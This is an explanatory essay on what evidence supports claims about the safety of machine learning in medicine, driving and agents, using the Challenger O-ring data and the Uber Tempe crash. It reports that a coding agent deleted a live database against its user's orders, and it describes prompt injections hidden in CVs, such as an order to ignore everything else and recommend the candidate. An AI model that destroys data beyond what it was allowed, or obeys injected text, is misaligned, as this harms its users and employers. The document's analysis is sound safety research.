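# Case studies, theory and systematic records as evidence for the safety of machine learning in high-stakes use

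## What a claim of safety says and what would support it

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program, called the model, gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. For example, a model trained on many labelled X-rays can produce a label for a new one. A deployed system is the model in use together with the scanner or camera that feeds it, the software that acts on its output, the staff who read that output and may overrule it, and anything else around it. Some of these systems help to read breast scans and some drive cars. Medicine and driving are high-stakes domains, where a mistake can injure or kill someone. Engineers call systems used in such domains safety-critical.

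People disagree about whether these systems are safe enough, and they cite different kinds of evidence. One person cites a fatal crash, another a theoretical argument that such systems must fail on unfamiliar inputs, and a third a table of crash rates. Often these do not contradict each other, because they support different claims.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. It counts a system as safe when its risk falls below the level that society tolerates in that setting. No system has zero risk, and the tolerable level changes over time. For example, the Wright brothers accepted a danger that no airline passenger would accept now. We therefore can't say whether a system is safe until someone specifies its use and how much harm they would tolerate.

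### A system in its setting

A model causes harm only when its output moves something, such as a steering wheel, or when a person acts on it, as a doctor might on a wrong radiation dose. *Safety*, a textbook chapter for people who build products with machine learning, borrows an example from the engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A valve that releases gas as the pressure rises makes the tank safer even if the walls stay thin. Improving a model's accuracy is like thickening the walls. The model makes fewer errors, but the consequences of an error still depend on the rest of the system.

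The safety of a system depends as much on where it is used as on its parts. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, imagine the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so it has to limit the force it uses on them. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they start work. The National Academies describe a similar, frequent problem with medical imaging systems. Developers train a system on data from a university hospital, and then a hospital with many rural patients or military veterans adopts it. The model hasn't changed, but cases that were rare in training are now common, and the error rate goes up.

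Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor state the general point in the title of their AI Snake Oil essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. Their argument is mainly about misuse. For example, a phishing email is an ordinary email, and the model that writes it has no access to the malicious page behind the link. They admit exceptions, such as content that is harmful however it is used. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some safety measures belong at the level of the model. That seems right, but it concerns where to put safeguards, and finding out how much harm occurs still requires looking at the system in use.

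An *incident* is an event in which a deployed system caused harm or contributed to it. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a car braking late and stopping a foot short of a cyclist. Official definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count, so two incident totals may not be comparable. *Attribution* is the judgement that the machine-learning component, rather than something else, contributed to a harm. This can be hard even when the physical evidence is available. *Safety* gives the example of a delivery robot that goes too fast along a pavement without recognising pedestrians. The cause could be a failed pedestrian detector, a misjudgement of the right speed for the conditions, a bug in the speed controller, broken brakes, or more than one of these.

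### Four kinds of claim

An *existence claim* is a claim that a kind of failure can happen, for example that a model that reads mammograms can miss a tumour a radiologist would have caught, or that a driverless car can fail to recognise a pedestrian. One well-documented case proves such a claim for that version of the system, however long the system then runs without trouble.

A *causal claim* is a claim that a stated factor produced a failure. An example is that a model missed a tumour because its training scans came from a different make of scanner, or that a car hit a pedestrian because its detector works badly on wet roads at night. Investigators have to show that the failure would not have occurred without that factor, not just that it occurred. They can do this by reconstructing the event in detail or by running the system again with only that factor changed.

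A *frequency claim* gives a rate, which for driving might be two injury crashes per million miles. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening with AI support. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last round. The rate with AI support was 1.55 per 1,000 women, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

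A *comparative claim* holds that a system does less or more harm than what it replaces, for example that a driverless fleet injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets. MASAI made a comparative claim too. The trial split 105,934 women evenly between AI-supported screening and standard double reading without AI, and the second group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000. The researchers concluded that AI support was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin they had fixed beforehand, which is a weaker claim than that it was better. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates come to roughly 82 cancers with AI and 93 without, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline, which is true of the count but goes further than the non-inferiority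 result.

### Counting uses as well as failures

Frequency and comparative claims both need a denominator. That denominator is *exposure*, the amount of use over which failures are counted, such as miles driven or patients seen.

In an invented example, hospitals report 40 failures of system A and 10 of system B, but they have used A 10 million times and B only 100,000 times. A has four times as many reported failures as B, but B's rate of reported failures is 25 times as high, at 100 per million uses compared with 4 for A.

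The new ranking is based on reported failures, and A's users may report a smaller share of them than B's users do. For that alone to reverse the ranking, A's users would have to leave out more than 96 percent of A's failures while B's users reported every one. This is possible when reporting is voluntary, but anyone who defends B on this ground should have to show it. A may also get the easier patients. Division doesn't correct for that or for differences in severity, since a bruise and a death each count as one failure.

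Commercial aviation has a well-established accident rate. The National Academies give the 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets as 0.11 per million sectors (single flights from take-off to landing). At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident. Few machine-learning systems have been used nearly as much as commercial jets, and a short record with no failures is compatible with a failure rate well above zero (the "rule of three" gives a quick upper limit).

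### The flights that came back undamaged

*Selection on failure* means studying only the occasions when something went wrong. It is another form of the missing denominator problem, and even careful people make this mistake. The standard example comes from outside machine learning.

The space shuttle Challenger was lost soon after launch on 28 January 1986, with seven astronauts aboard. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the accident to failed seals in a joint between two segments of the right booster rocket. The seals were rubber-like O-rings, and hot gas had eroded or blown past such rings on some earlier flights. The forecast for the launch was 31°F. The rings had been at 53°F on the coldest earlier flight. The evening before the launch, staff of NASA and of Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a three-hour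 teleconference about whether the cold mattered.

Seven earlier flights had damage in the type of joint that failed, at joint temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest flight had three damaged rings, the warmest had two, and the other five had one each, so a trend with temperature is hard to see. According to the Rogers Commission, the managers compared only these flights.

Now add the others. Twenty-four shuttles had flown, and the boosters of one sank at sea, which leaves 23. Montana State University's *Challenger Shuttle O-Ring Data* lists them flight by flight, and the count comes out like this:

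| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with damage, all 23 | Flights with damage, leak check at 200 psi only |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 66°F or above | 3 of 19 | 2 of 11 |

(The Rogers Commission has 3 of 20 in the warm group, apparently because it included the flight with the lost boosters.)

Only four flights had ever launched in the cold, and all four came back damaged. Three warm flights were also damaged, so looking at the damaged flights alone shows little sign of a temperature effect. But if temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250. This calculation slightly overstates the evidence, because the line between cold and warm was drawn after looking at the data.

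The right-hand column includes only flights tested at 200 psi, to check whether test pressure rather than cold might explain the damage. Technicians tested the seals with pressurised air before each flight, and from early 1984 they raised the pressure in these joints to 200 psi. That could blow holes in the protective putty and let jets of hot gas reach the rings. Damage occurred on 1 of 8 flights before the pressure was raised and 6 of 15 afterwards, and every cold flight was in the later group. The check is crude, but the link between cold and damage remains among the 200 psi flights.

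Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a thorough analysis of the 23 flights in 1989, in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*. They used logistic regressions, which estimate how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome changes with some quantity, and found strong evidence of a temperature effect. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, and that waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 percent. In their introduction, which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, they explain that the undamaged flights were left off the plot because people felt those flights gave no information about the effect of temperature. Cherry also considers what would have happened if the warmest damaged flight had had one bad ring instead of two. The misleading U-shape would have disappeared, and the partial plot might have led people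 to the right answer by luck.

An earlier analysis of the same flights makes the mechanics easy to follow. In the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, from 1988, the fitted curve for the chance *p* that gas erodes the main ring in a given joint, at temperature *t* and 200 psi, is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 8.3 − 0.17*t*

The regression puts *p* at about 3 percent at 70°F, about a third at 53°F, and 95 percent at 31°F. The temperature term was statistically significant and the pressure term was not. But the 90 percent interval for *p* at 31°F runs from about one half to one, because 31°F is 22 degrees below the lowest temperature in the data. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, consider this a basic defect of using such regressions here, and would rely on experts' engineering judgement to forecast outside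 the observed range. Their objection applies to the exact probability at 31°F and does not affect the contrast between 4 of 4 and 3 of 19.

The Thiokol engineers recommended against flying below 53°F, and their own managers overruled them after NASA asked for a second look, according to a correction that Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002) wrote with Roger Boisjoly. Boisjoly was one of the engineers who opposed the launch, so he was an interested party, though a well-informed one. The popular story that the engineers missed the danger because they drew the wrong graph is unfair to them. They had calculated ring temperatures for only two flights, and Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures months earlier but never received them. This is hard to reconcile with the account by Dalal and his co-authors, in which the plot of seven flights played an important part in the teleconference, but in both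 accounts nobody was looking at the undamaged flights.

The engineers did have evidence of a mechanism. In a bench test, a colleague had squeezed a ring between two plates and then drawn the plates apart. The ring kept contact at 100°F, but lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. This is evidence for a causal claim even without a flight record. The flight record would have added how often damage occurred, which would have let the engineers answer the objection that one of the damaged flights had launched at 75°F.

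Any collection of failure records can mislead in the same way. If seven out of ten crashes of a driverless car happened at dusk, we can't tell whether the car is more likely to crash at dusk without knowing how much of its driving it does then.

### The kinds of evidence

Accounts of single failures range from the *anecdote*, which reports an event without close examination, to the *case study*, which is a detailed investigation of what happened and why. Theoretical arguments are inferences from how machine learning works to what it cannot do, or cannot do reliably. Systematic records cover many uses at once. Some rest on *passive reporting*, where an event enters the record only if somebody chooses to report it, as with most incident databases and much of the reporting on medical devices. Others measure events relative to exposure, as crash rates do. Researchers also produce records by running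 clinical trials, which may assign patients to care with or without the system, and *external validations*, which test a model on data from places or times that its developers did not use. A *systematic review* uses a stated method to find and appraise all the studies on a question. Engineers can also offer evidence about how they developed the system, for example that they looked for hazards and built in a safeguard against each one they found. A *safety case* draws on any or all of this evidence. McDermid and colleagues describe it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment.

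## Theoretical arguments about the limits of machine learning

Most of the debate about what machine learning cannot do centers on four theoretical arguments. They concern changes in the cases a model is applied to, the choice among models with equal test scores, false statements by language models, and the impossibility of a program that checks all other programs.

### When the cases change

Developers usually hold back part of their data, train the model on the rest, and then count its errors on the held-back cases. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives the worth of that count. If the developers fix the model first and then test it on *n* cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ

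true error rate ≤ test error rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2*n* )

With 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, the last term is 1.2 percentage points. A model that errs on 5 percent of the test cases then has a true error rate of at most 6.2 percent, unless the developers drew an unusually easy sample, which happens at most one time in twenty. If the developers tried 1,000 models on the same cases and kept the best, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(1000/δ) and the margin grows to 2.2 points.

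The "true error rate" here is the error rate over the distribution that the test cases came from, meaning all possible cases and the probability of each. The bound requires the test cases to be independent draws from that distribution. It applies to real use only if the cases in use come from the same distribution. When they don't, researchers call this *distribution shift*. The National Academies point out that learning theory has traditionally assumed a single, unchanging distribution, but that the distribution inevitably changes in real applications.

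Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner that supplies 30 percent of its scans, and the images are unlike any in the test set. The model could in principle get every one of them wrong, so the upper bound on its error rate rises from 6.2 percent to about 34 percent. This argument shows that the 6.2 percent bound is no longer guaranteed, but it doesn't predict the actual error rate, which might still be 5 percent.

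In practice, only some shifts in the data make a model less accurate. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a tumour-classification model on images from two outside sites. The images from both sites differed a lot from those of the home site, but the model became substantially less accurate at only one of them. Detecting a shift therefore gives a hospital a reason to recheck the model's accuracy, but doesn't show that accuracy has fallen.

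### Equal scores, different models

A second problem is that many different models can pass even a perfectly sound test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do equally well on held-back data. Training usually starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. Two runs that differ only in the seed can produce models with the same score but different inner workings. The test cannot distinguish these models, so it depends on chance which one the developers ship and how that model behaves on cases unlike those in the test.

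Underspecified training produces models that make different mistakes, and testing them on more held-back data of the same kind won't show which model makes which mistake. Flawed data can instead push every model towards the same mistake. In one set of skin photographs, for example, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous, and a model trained on the photographs came to rely on the ink.

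D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed. They also trained 30 copies of a larger classifier, BiT, that differed only in random choices during the last stage of training. They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs and on corrupted versions of the same ones. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

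| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, so the prediction holds. But all the copies lost around 56 points, and the seed made a difference of only two or three points between them, so the change in the images caused most of the loss in this experiment.

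The medical tests are smaller and closer to real use. The group trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The copies differed more from each other on the new camera than on the standard test, and sampling noise would not easily explain the increase (*p* = 0.007). The group also compared the *calibration* of two copies. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 30 percent of the patients to whom it gives a 30 percent chance of disease have it. Their calibration was almost the same on the four familiar cameras and clearly different on the new one.

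A similar test with ten copies of a skin-condition model is weaker evidence. The group checked whether the copies' accuracy varied between skin types by more than chance, and one of the four types stood out (*p* = 0.03). With four types tested, chance alone would produce at least one such result about 11 percent of the time. The group presents these figures as exploratory.

A model retrained by the same recipe to the same score is therefore a new model, and a hospital's experience with the old one on a particular camera may not transfer. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds also raises the amount of evidence a researcher needs before claiming that one medical imaging model beats another. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) finds that equally good medical models give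 some patients conflicting predictions. This happens less often with higher-capacity models that are also more accurate, and when developers run several models together and let the group abstain.

### A floor under false statements

The arguments so far both remove an upper limit on errors, but work on language models, the systems behind chatbots, has established a lower limit. These models sometimes produce plausible false statements, called hallucinations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that under certain conditions the models must hallucinate at or above a certain rate, even if their training text contains no errors.

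The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch, which nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose one in five training documents contains such a fact and no other document repeats it. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the chance that the next document contains a fact absent from the training text is then also about one in five. A calibrated model will match that rate, so about a fifth of what it generates will be statements absent from that text. Nearly all of these will be false, because the model cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous.

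With 99 percent probability, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − *C* − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

where *M* is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, *C* measures how far the model is from calibrated, *F*/*H* is the ratio of true to false statements of the relevant kind, and *n* is the number of training documents. The last two terms are usually tiny. The theorem also needs a regularity assumption, that after training every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability of turning up. *Innovation* (2026) spells out how much depends on this. Without the part about expected probabilities, the bound becomes empty once the training text is large enough relative to the number of possible statements.

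The theorem gives no reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, or to invent references to articles, since most articles appear many times in the training text. Kalai and Vempala say that it doesn't make hallucination inevitable. The theorem covers base models, which have only been trained to predict text. Later training can reduce hallucinations, though it makes the model less well calibrated.

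*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". It compares generating a valid answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Roughly, a model's error rate when generating is at least twice its error rate when judging. Where there is no pattern to learn, as with birthdays, models judge badly and therefore generate badly too. If a model is trained on a billion examples about birthdays, and a fifth of them are questions that appear only once, the paper's formula implies an error rate of at least about 19 percent for a calibrated model.

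A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem because its lower bound on errors subtracts a miscalibration term. This term compares how often the answers that the model rates as likely occur in its own output and in the training data. For the model that always abstains, it is about equal to the share of training questions that had a real answer, which is enough to lower the bound to zero. Developers can therefore choose between a calibrated model that makes errors and an uncalibrated one that might not. Kalai and colleagues give a practical example of an uncalibrated model, a system with a database and a calculator that answers what it can look up or compute and otherwise abstains.

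"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that finished products still hallucinate, even though they could abstain, because benchmarks reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a developer who wants a high score does better with a model that guesses. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than, for example, 90 percent confident, then giving 1 point for a right answer and deducting 9 for a wrong one. At exactly 90 percent confidence, answering has an expected score of zero, the same as abstaining.

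The developer of a medical chatbot therefore partly decides how often it makes false statements. Lowering that rate sends more questions back to a doctor or nurse, and whether patients are better off depends on what happens to those questions. The formula also can't predict the rate for a real product. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports experiments on the first bound in which the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its size and the data set. The paper therefore relies on the qualitative finding that rare facts and good calibration both tend to go with more hallucination.

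### No checker for every program

The last argument is that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever do something dangerous. This follows from Turing's 1936 work on whether programs halt and a generalisation that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

Suppose somebody had written a checker that takes any program, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the program will ever open a certain valve. Someone else could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, opens the valve if the checker reports that it never will, and otherwise stops without opening it. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no such checker can exist. Questions like this one are called *undecidable*.

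Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable rules out a single procedure that works on every program, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, and engineers have produced many. They can write the program so that it is easy to analyse, or use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". The halting problem isn't an obstacle for a typical neural network that labels images, because the network does a fixed number of calculations and stops. The number of possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels is finite, about 10^1888, so a computer could in principle check them all, but in practice it would never finish.

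Verification tools can analyze a network without testing every possible input one by one. They commonly check whether the label stays the same for every image within a small distance of a given one. One approach calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take and, where the ranges are too loose to give an answer, splits the problem into cases. The number of cases can grow exponentially. According to the National Academies, these methods work for small networks and small images, but they remain orders of magnitude short of handling the networks used for real perception tasks and cannot feasibly scale to give meaningful safety guarantees for large language models. A proof about small changes to pixels also covers little of what happens on the road, because conditions such as snow change the pixels a lot.

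A safety guarantee can sometimes come from outside the model. If a few lines of ordinary code block any drug dose above a fixed maximum, engineers can verify those lines, and the limit then holds whatever the model recommends. The code does not catch a wrong dose below the maximum.

### From "no guarantee" to "unsafe"

These results do not by themselves show that machine learning is unsafe in high-stakes work, though people often take them to. A system is unsafe if its risk is above the level that people tolerate, and none of the four arguments establishes how large that risk is. Under distribution shift, an upper bound on the error rate no longer holds, and underspecification means that models with equal scores can behave differently. Undecidability has no bearing on how often any particular system fails. The lower bound on hallucinations comes closest to a claim about frequency, but it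 applies to false statements from an idealised base model, and a false statement causes injury only if someone relies on it.

Human operators also work without guarantees. No theorem limits the error rate of a radiologist who moves to a new hospital. A driving test covers a small sample of driving on roads near the test centre, and examiners pass people who will later meet ice and fog for the first time. If the lack of a guarantee made an operator unsafe, we would have to stop all human driving as well. Ordinary software is in the same position, since Turing's result applies to it too.

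One reasonable reply is that people may cope better with unfamiliar cases. The National Academies describe a racing drone, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the track slightly, the human champions easily outflew the trained drones. This result from one sport doesn't show how a model that reads mammograms compares with a radiologist on a new scanner, but it is the right kind of comparison to make. The other reply is that a thousand hospitals may run copies of the same model, so a change that makes one copy fail can make all of them fail in the same week. Radiologists' mistakes are less likely to coincide.

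Both replies make comparative claims, which only measurement can settle. For example, nobody has proved that driverless cars behave safely, but researchers can compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. Theory supports a weaker conclusion, that nobody has shown a particular system to be safe for a particular use. If a regulator puts the burden of proof on the developer, that can be reason enough to refuse approval.

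### What theory is good for before deployment

The best argument for theoretical evidence is that it is available before a system is used on patients or roads. At that point there is no accident record, and testing alone can establish very low failure rates only with enormous amounts of trouble-free use. People can also use theory to decide where to look for failures. Distribution shift is a reason to check new equipment and new populations, and hallucination is a reason to check rarely mentioned facts.

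Clalit Health Services, a large Israeli health organisation, followed this advice. It uses a model to predict which chronic patients are at risk of being hospitalised, and it monitors the data that go into the model. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that in mid-2023 the monitoring detected a change in the values of a blood test for the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. Investigators traced the change to a new testing kit that Clalit had adopted in March; the model itself had not changed. Such a change may or may not do harm, as the pathology study shows, but without the monitoring nobody would have known to check whether it did.

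*Validation is not enough* gives broader support for the prediction. It followed several clinical AI systems after deployment within a single institution. All had met their validation criteria, but the performance of every system later changed materially, even though its parameters, input features and intended use stayed the same. So a model can receive new kinds of cases without moving to another hospital, because conditions within the same hospital change.

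The Epic Sepsis Model, used in hundreds of US hospitals, is ambiguous evidence for the theory of distribution shift. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that when outside researchers tested the model at a large academic centre, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18 percent of all hospitalisations. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The patients may have differed from those the model was trained on, or the model may never have been very good. A hospital that took distribution shift seriously would have tested the model on its own patients before buying it, and the result would have been useful whichever explanation was right.

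### Adversarial inputs in the records

Theory can also direct attention to problems that rarely occur in practice. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model fail. The alteration is often too small for people to see. In the best-studied version, the attacker calculates it from the model's gradients, which measure how each small change to the input affects the output. Researchers have known since 2013 that this method works on image classifiers, and experiments have shown that it could fool the vision systems of cars.

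Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, knew of no documented case in which a malicious actor had used gradient-based adversarial examples to cause harm in a production system, although the 2013 paper had more than 18,000 citations by then. Real attackers used simpler methods against vision systems, such as wearing a mask. The statement dates from early 2025 and covers only documented cases. A successful attack might go undocumented because it looked like an ordinary error.

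*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) roughly compares reported AI incidents with the topics of security research. It uses about 320 incidents, up to the end of 2024, that involved AI companies in its sample and were recorded in a public database covering a wide range of harms. Adversarial examples and model theft together made up less than 10 percent of these incidents. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26 percent, and failures and limitations of the systems themselves for 25 percent. More than half of 359 papers on AI security and safety from four leading security conferences were about attacks on models, including the poisoning of training data. The paper describes this comparison as less precise than the rest of its work. The incidents also reflect what journalists and volunteers report, while the conference papers reflect what security researchers choose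 to study, and researchers have good reason to study an attack before it becomes common.

For language models, there is now one rate of attempted attacks out of a known total. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides text in a document so that a model reading the document will act on it. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports hidden injections in about 1 percent of 196,682 real CVs from a recruitment company. This figure counts attempts, which may have no effect. The researchers checked their detectors by hand on a small sample and found few false alarms, but the detectors may also have missed some injections, so the true share could be higher.

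Earlier research established that such attacks could happen, but it was less helpful in predicting their form. Most of it concerned hidden instructions, such as an order to ignore everything else and recommend the candidate. More than 90 percent of the injections in the CVs contained no instruction, so a defence that looks only for instructions would miss them. Applicants had mostly added invisible lists of skills or made-up experience, for instance in white text on a white background.

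The same gap exists for AI agents, which take actions through software tools. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 public records. These include attempts and laboratory demonstrations, so the total is not a count of harmful incidents. Of the 487, 110 are real-world attacks or attempted attacks, and 92 of those did harm. Another 92 records are failures with no attacker, and 87 of those did harm. The remaining 285 are weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated, and 5 of those did harm. The registry has no exposure data, and its compilers, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn that it gives no failure rates.

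They also compared their records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, each containing an attacker's instruction. So InjecAgent has no test for what reportedly happened in July 2025, when a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, after its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing.

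## Investigations of single accidents

A registry entry may record that a coding agent deleted a database, but it rarely includes the reason. Finding the reason requires a case study. Investigators first reconstruct what happened, in what order, and what each person or component was doing at each point. They then list every explanation they can think of and work out what traces each would have left. After a car crash, for example, there should be alcohol in the driver's blood if the driver was drunk, and a worn or broken part if the brakes failed. Because the explanations predict different traces, investigators can rule out some and find support for others from a single accident.

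Two of the tests of this kind that the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named in the 1990s are especially useful here. A *hoop test* looks for evidence that should exist if the explanation is true. Failing the test rules the explanation out, or nearly so, but passing proves little because rival explanations may pass too. A *smoking-gun test* looks for evidence that is unlikely unless the explanation is true. Finding that evidence strongly supports the explanation, while not finding it weakens the explanation only slightly. In the Challenger inquiry, film of the launch showed smoke puffing from a joint of the right booster within the first second, which is hard to explain unless the seal there had leaked.

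Bayes' rule puts numbers on the difference:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

With invented figures, and starting from even odds, the two tests come out like this:

| | Chance of the evidence if true | Chance if false | Odds if found | Odds if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test | 95% | 50% | 1.9 to 1 | 1 to 10 |
| Smoking-gun test | 30% | 1% | 30 to 1 | 1 to 1.4 |

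Accident investigators almost never have such figures. They have to judge how surprising each trace would be if their preferred explanation were wrong, and they can misjudge it. They can also leave the true cause off their list of possible causes, in which case ruling out the other candidates makes a wrong answer look well supported.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, investigated the crash for 20 months. Its investigators had the car's data log, video from a camera that faced the operator, blood tests and evidence about how Uber ran its testing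 program.

The timeline below combines figures from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) with details from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), Streetsblog SF (2019) and *Blind Spot*, a short article from DeepLearning.AI.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
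| 5.6 to 1.5 | The software changes its classification several times and restarts its tracking each time |
| 1.5 | She is partly in the car's lane; the software treats her as a stationary object and plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | The software registers that it can neither stop nor swerve in time |
| About 1 | The operator looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alarm |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer left |
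| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The log shows that the sensors detected the person crossing in the dark when the car was still more than 100 metres away. The explanation that they missed the person therefore fails its hoop test, which required the log to contain no early detection. The NTSB also ruled out a mechanical fault in the car, and tiredness, intoxication or inexperience in the operator.

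The software detected Herzberg, but each time it reclassified her it lost the history of her movement, and without that history it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path. The underlying design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to investigators quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A log of changing labels and restarted tracks is strong evidence for this explanation, because software that had recognised a pedestrian crossing the road would probably not have produced one.

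According to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, which summarises the early findings, Uber said that it did not enable emergency braking under computer control because it wanted to avoid erratic behaviour. The NTSB's final report was more specific. It criticised a design that ruled out emergency braking when a crash had become unavoidable and left it to the operator to brake hard to soften the impact. By a rough calculation, if the car had braked hard from a little over 40 mph (at 0.7 *g*, after a third of a second's delay), it would have hit Herzberg at between 20 and 30 mph, which pedestrians are much more likely to survive. Uber had also turned off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

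The video shows the operator looking down towards her phone for long periods, which proves that she was distracted. The distraction could have caused the death only if Herzberg appeared early enough for an attentive operator to react. The road was dry and lit, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the "probable cause". The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to deal with *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. The agency attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture at Uber, which had no proper way of assessing risks and lacked staff with a background in safety management.

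I don't think this ranking follows from the evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Uber told the investigators its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber was an interested party, but if it was right, better software would have prevented the death just as surely as a better operator. When several factors were each necessary, a case study can identify them, but which one to call *the* cause depends on what the investigators want to emphasise. The claim about safety culture is also harder to test than the others, because the log and the video cannot show that better supervision would have kept this operator's eyes on the road.

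The investigation of the Tempe crash found that the sensors had picked up the victim more than five seconds before the collision, and that the software would not brake hard for a collision it could no longer avoid. A table of crashes would leave out these details and record only a pedestrian death at night, on a dry road, with the automation on. A thousand such records could show how often these deaths happen and perhaps that they happen more after dark. The details from the investigation pointed to particular repairs. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking systems available during automated driving. The reason this would help was clear without a crash rate, and the NTSB judged that it reduced the risk of further testing.

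### Records of what an AI agent did

Investigators of AI agents need records equivalent to the car's log and the camera. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an incident into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as a malicious web page, and "cognitive errors" (observable mistakes in how the agent handles information and chooses actions). It then identifies the records investigators need to tell these causes apart. They need activity logs, including everything that went into the model and the reasoning it wrote out before acting (its *chain of thought*), documentation of the system and its recent changes, and details of the tools the agent used. For serious incidents they may also need access to the same version of the model, so that they can run it again.

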